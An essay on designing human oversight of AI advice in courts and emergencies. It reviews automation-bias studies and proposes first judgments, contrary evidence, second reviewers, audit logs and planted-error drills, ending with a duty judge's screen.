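A newer trial found no benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the others answered first and could then change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy to 90%,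 60%, 50% and 0% in successive blocks of ten recordings.

In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since the AI was always wrong and there were only two answers to choose from, the groups' over-reliance rates were 48% and 35%. A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain this gap, so the result doesn't establish that answering first did harm.

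The accuracy of the participants' unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Some may have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

The setting was artificial, and few real systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero in about an hour. But other studies also count against the rule. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task is closer to the duty judge's than most. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists, cites a 2014 controlled trial that found forcing strategies ineffective against bias in diagnosis.

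Over-reliance on AI may depend on which question people are asked. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind the plan reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if one step changed, but that question reduced over-reliance less, so designers shouldn't choose between questions by asking users which they like. Asking both may have been worse than asking one, so designers also shouldn't assume that two safeguards are better than one.

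A better reason to record a first judgment is that others can later see whether the advice changed the official's mind. In the Mississippi case, nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell whether he had decided before the AI draft existed, which a time-stamped note would have shown. This argument rests on reasoning alone, but it holds even if recording a first judgment never makes a decision more accurate.

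Tapping "leaning toward yes" takes a couple of seconds, and forming that judgment takes as long as reading the evidence, which the official should do anyway. In some emergencies, people form a first judgment without being required to. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 35 medical providers decided whether simulated patients needed life-saving interventions. The AI's recommendations usually appeared after the providers had made an initial decision, and some said the recommendations prompted them to check it. Providers decided more accurately with the AI's information and recommendations than without AI support. When a delay of a few seconds could cause harm, a system should show its advice as soon as it is ready and record whether the person had already acted.

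### Judge Schlegel's order of work

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, has developed a fuller version of this rule for courts. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) divides work on a case into ten phases.

1. The judge or a clerk reads the briefs and record, does preliminary research and works out a direction, without generative AI.
2. An AI tool summarizes the facts and arguments in a neutral memo that draws no conclusions.
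3. Staff test the tool's grasp of the case by asking for the strongest argument supporting the lower court's ruling, then the best counterargument.
4. They write down any errors it made.
5. Once the court has chosen a position, the tool drafts a ruling that reaches that result.
6. Staff revise the draft's style.
7. The tool checks the draft for doubtful facts and citations.
8. People check every citation and compare every factual claim with the record.
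9. Each month, chambers reviews recurring errors and whether the tool saved time.
10. Staff maintain a shared collection of instructions that worked.

*The Order of Work*, a later article by Schlegel, proposes building this sequence into court software. The tools that organize the record would stay locked until a clerk or staff member confirmed that they had read the filings and completed an initial analysis. The drafting tools would open only after the judge had reviewed the record, discussed the case with staff, and set a preliminary direction.

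The workflow addresses the risk that a judge will accept a fluent draft without deciding the matter independently. It also avoids the situation Schlicker and colleagues tested, in which physicians gave an answer and then saw the AI contradict it. Schlegel's tool never recommends a result, so the judge has no AI verdict to defer to. The argument is good, but nobody appears to have run a trial of the workflow. Schlegel describes it as one judge's evolving approach and suggests starting with small matters.

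A locked tool can't detect whether someone has read a file or only ticked the box saying so. Phase 8 requires a person to look for each witness in the record, so it would probably have done more than the lock to catch the invented witnesses in Mississippi.

Even a neutral memo limits what a judge considers. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel describes an AI tool's memo he found careful, balanced and free of obvious inventions. His law clerk then told him, correctly, that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide. The memo left out mootness because nobody had asked the tool about it. He could add that question to his instructions, but the next case may depend on a different one.

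Other judges who use AI also say that they make the decision themselves. One judge writes in Law360's *Judges On AI* that she does her own analysis before and after using the tools. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) quotes Xavier Rodriguez as saying that, in a hypothetical age-discrimination case, he would begin his review by uploading all the evidence and asking the AI to find potentially discriminatory statements. He says that he doesn't rely on AI to decide how to rule, but such a list could shape his first impression of the case.

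Rodriguez, Schlegel and three others wrote a new guide for American judges. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026), the guide tells judges that they "must personally own all rulings" issued in their names and should avoid opaque risk assessments in bail and sentencing.

It is unclear how much time the workflow takes. Schlegel recommends measuring whether drafting gets faster, but reading the whole file first uses up much of the time that AI might save. There is time for that in an appeal, but often not when a protection order is needed at 2 a.m.

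### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can make officials less likely to notice when an AI recommendation is wrong, even though agencies often ask vendors for them to help officials catch errors. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, including wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

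According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A flood screen might show "The river at Hunt rose 6 feet in the last 30 minutes" and link to the gauge, which an official can check in five seconds. A hydrologist could need an hour to check "High risk from soil moisture and upstream flow," though it sounds more thorough.

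People don't always look at explanations when they need them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a screen that recommended drug doses. The 19 physicians whose eye-tracking worked looked more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But they didn't look more often at the explanations, the chart or the monitor when a recommendation was unsafe. A link to the evidence may go unused, so the screen should put the most important patient reading next to the advice.

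The screen should also show how uncertain the estimate is and how old the data are, because an official can't tell either from the recommendation alone. For example, it might read "8% chance, plausible range 3–15%; 4 of 6 gauges reporting; oldest reading 12 minutes old". Once the readings are older than an agreed limit, the advice should disappear rather than turn gray.

Participants in Faas and colleagues' design workshops wanted confidence scores, and Schlicker and colleagues recommend indicators of uncertainty, but neither study tested whether these reduce errors. The case for showing how old the data is rests on reasoning alone. Uncertainty and data age each take a few seconds to read. The uncertainty estimate has to be based on the system's past performance, because a chatbot can report high confidence when it is wrong.

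### Contrary evidence and urgent warrants

Police who apply for a search warrant in England and Wales have a duty of candor because the judge hears only their side. The Law Commission's *Search Warrants* (2018) defines this duty as full and frank disclosure of all relevant information, including anything that might count against granting the warrant. An advisory system could likewise show the strongest fact against its own recommendation.

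A screen that recommends an action should also show one fact that counts against it. A screen that recommends a protection order might add "Police records matched by name only", and one that recommends evacuation might add "The gauge upstream is falling". Reading one line takes about five seconds. The rule rests mainly on reasoning, with indirect support from Ghosh and colleagues' result on questioning assumptions. Where possible, the contrary fact should come from separate data or a simple fixed check, because a model that chooses both the advice and the contrary fact may miss the same things both times.

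*Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, from the US National Center for State Courts, is a bench card (a short reference sheet) for judges who must rule quickly on warrants, especially in emergencies or when they hear from only one side. It warns that AI tools such as facial recognition need closer scrutiny even when time is short, because a warrant can deprive someone of liberty. It directs judges to consider the reliability, sufficiency and source of the information.

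A duty judge could turn those headings into three questions:

- **Source:** Which record is this, who entered it, and how do we know it belongs to this person?
- **Reliability:** How often is this kind of match or score wrong?
- **Sufficiency:** Would the sworn facts justify the order if I ignored the software?

The last question is the most useful at 2 a.m., since a "yes" makes the other two less urgent. If the answer is "no", the judge is relying on the software and needs to know whether that reliance is justified. Someone who knows the file might answer all three in a minute or two. NCSC's companion cards, described in its *AI-generated evidence*, add questions about who has handled a digital file and what its metadata show, but answering those could take hours. There seems to be no published test of whether any of the cards changes judges' decisions.

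### Accepting and refusing on equal terms

Designers can fix a screen that makes refusing advice harder than accepting it by giving both choices the same number of steps and buttons of the same size, with neither selected in advance. This rule is based on reasoning alone and adds no delay.

Faas and colleagues' workshops suggest that a button can also change how people see their job. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. When they designed their own screens, they removed the "accept" button for individual tests and added ways to sort out borderline cases. That design suits a reviewer who checks only a sample of a system's work, but an official who issues orders must decide every case and so needs both buttons.

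Requiring decision-makers to give a short reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice makes it harder to accept the advice without thinking. Picking a reason from a list, such as "gauge confirmed" or "caller confirmed", takes about five seconds. When the decision is whether to sound a siren, they can give the reason afterwards.

The evidence for requiring officials to pick a reason from a list when they accept AI advice is weak. Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, has a similar requirement. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* explains that the software leaves bracketed gaps that officers must fill with details such as names and legal justifications. Filling a gap makes an officer read that sentence, but perhaps not the rest of the report. Officials could also pick the same reason every time. If one reason accounts for nearly all acceptances,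 a supervisor should assume that officials are picking it as a formality.

### A second person and an expiry time

Some orders do harm that no later hearing can repair. For those, a second person can catch what a tired or hurried decision-maker missed. Police in England and Wales already use this check for warrant applications. The College of Policing's *Search powers, and obtaining and executing search warrants* says that a supervisor should authorize an application before it reaches a court.

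Adding a second reviewer does not always reduce errors. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as students who worked alone. If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 9%. But if the second reviewer knows that a colleague approved a recommendation and trusts that approval, the pair may still miss close to 30%. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence and record a view before learning what the colleague decided.

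Festor and colleagues provide a reason to make the check compulsory. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. People with the authority to issue orders tend to be senior, so they may be the least likely to use an optional check. In some trials, an experimenter playing a nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time. The doctors were usually right to resist, since they had mostly rejected unsafe advice, but the result suggests that a second person needs the power to stop an order, not only the chance to comment.

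A second person's check can take a few minutes if a colleague is on call and much longer if nobody is. Which choice needs the check depends on the harm each could cause. Sounding a siren should not require a second person's approval. Refusing a protection order may be the irreversible choice, so a second judge may be more useful before refusing an order than before granting one.

An expiry time addresses stale advice and temporary orders that nobody reviews. The recommendation lapses when its data pass an agreed age, and the order lapses on a stated date unless someone renews it. This rule is also supported only by reasoning. It doesn't slow the decision, but renewal takes work, and an order that lapses unnoticed could leave a woman unprotected. The system should warn the court well before the expiry date and schedule the hearing when the court issues the order.

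### Keeping the record and reviewing acceptances

After a bad order, people often disagree about what the official saw. The system should save the screen as it appeared, with the time, input data, software version and threshold. It should also save the official's first judgment, final choice and reason. Automatic logging takes none of the official's time. Reconstructing the advice later isn't enough, because an updated model may produce different advice from the same data.

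Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* says that a force using AI in a case should be able to produce, among other things, a complete record of the interaction. It describes allegations that a detective in Derbyshire used a chatbot to create case paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review. The criminal investigation continues, and prosecutors have brought no charges. The argument for keeping such records rests on examples like this and on reasoning, not on experimental trials.

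The person affected by an order should be able to see the relevant part of the log, or at least have a lawyer see it. Agencies should avoid using reading times to punish staff, because an official who knows that the log records them may leave a document open without reading it.

Most agencies review refusals because they look like exceptions, and staff learn that accepting is safe. Suppose officials accept 970 of 1,000 recommendations and 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. A review of the 30 refusals would miss all of the roughly 48 mistaken acceptances, while a random sample of 60 acceptances would include about three of them. Reviewers should read the saved copy of what the official saw on screen before they learn how the case turned out, because an ignored warning looks obvious to someone who knows that a flood followed.

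Individual users can't easily find these patterns. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that the AI was failing, even though it got four out of ten diagnoses wrong in the second block. A hospital that later checked those ten diagnoses would have good reason to suspect a fault, because a system with 96% accuracy would make four or more errors less than once in 2,000 sets of ten. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring. A monthly review might take staff several hours, but they wouldn't have to do it during an emergency.

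### Planted errors in drills

A drill can test whether staff notice when the AI's advice is wrong. Trainers insert some wrong recommendations into a simulated emergency and record which ones staff accept. They should never do this during a real emergency.

The intensive-care simulation is a good model for drills. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two dangerous ones. The first was always safe, to give the doctors some reason to trust the system. They said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion, but they would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. A drill therefore needs plenty of correct advice too, or someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

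Results depend heavily on how obvious the errors are. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses, and the doctors had no time pressure. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists received ten correct suggestions to build trust, then wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. An agency that plants only obvious errors will therefore learn little about how people handle subtle ones.

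A perfect score on a short drill is also weaker evidence than it looks. If someone misses a share *m* of wrong recommendations, the chance of catching all *n* in a drill is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

Staff who miss 14% of errors, or about one in seven, still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 planted errors, so a perfect score on 20 is compatible with that miss rate at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, staff would have to catch 59 out of 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If they missed one, the test would need 93 planted errors.

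If one recommendation in ten is wrong, 59 planted errors require 590 recommendations. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 20 hours, or two hours per person for a team of ten. But splitting the work means the result applies only to the team as a whole, because each member sees only about six errors. Someone who misses one error in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time.

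Staff who expect a drill may also be more alert than on an ordinary night. Trainers can reduce this problem by scattering occasional planted errors through routine exercises, though it then takes longer to reach 59 of them. There seems to be no direct evidence that such drills improve decisions in real emergencies, but they are one of the few ways to measure an over-reliance rate before anyone gets hurt.

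### The duty judge's screen

The duty judge's original screen showed a four-line summary, the words "Recommended: issue order" and one button. A better screen would start with the woman's sworn statement. The time available determines how many of the other rules it can follow.

| | Two minutes | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Sworn statement and the terms she requested | Statement, police file and earlier orders |
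| First judgment | One tap: grant, refuse or unsure | A sentence or two, before any advice appears |
| Advice | Only if the system advises against an order | All advice, with its past error rates |
| Warnings | "Matched by name only; one county searched" | Staff confirm identity and search other counties |
| Contrary evidence | One line | The best case for each side, with links to the file |
| Direct contact | A button to call the applicant or officer | A call to both |
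| Choice | Grant, refuse or pass to another judge, with equal buttons | The same, with each term approved separately |
| Reasons | One tap either way | Short written reasons, drafted only after she decides |
| Second person | Another judge reviews it in the morning | Another judge reviews it before a refusal or an unusually severe order |
| No response | The request goes to another judge | The same, with time to spare |
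| Expiry | The order ends at a hearing the system schedules | The same |
| Record | Saved automatically | Saved automatically |

The two-minute screen leaves out advice to grant an order because, in the earlier example, that advice added almost nothing. The system advised against an order for only 44 of the 1,000 requests, but most of those 44 didn't warrant one, so that advice is worth ten seconds of her attention. She should know that when no warning appears, the system favored an order, and that this is very little evidence that the request warrants one.

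Two minutes might allow 60 seconds for a short statement, 30 for the warnings and any advice, 20 to choose the terms and 10 for the two taps. That leaves no time for a phone call. If she needs to make one, she should be able to stop the clock, or to grant only the most urgent protection, such as keeping the man away from the house, and leave the decision about contact with his children to the hearing.

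Either screen would give a better chance to the man who shares a name with someone in the police records. The two-minute version would at least show the judge that nobody had checked the man's date of birth, and with two hours, a clerk could check it.

Someone also has to decide which version of the screen the judge sees. A police officer or vendor could mark every request as urgent, and the judge would always see the shorter one. The log should therefore record who set the time limit and why, and the judge should be able to change the limit.
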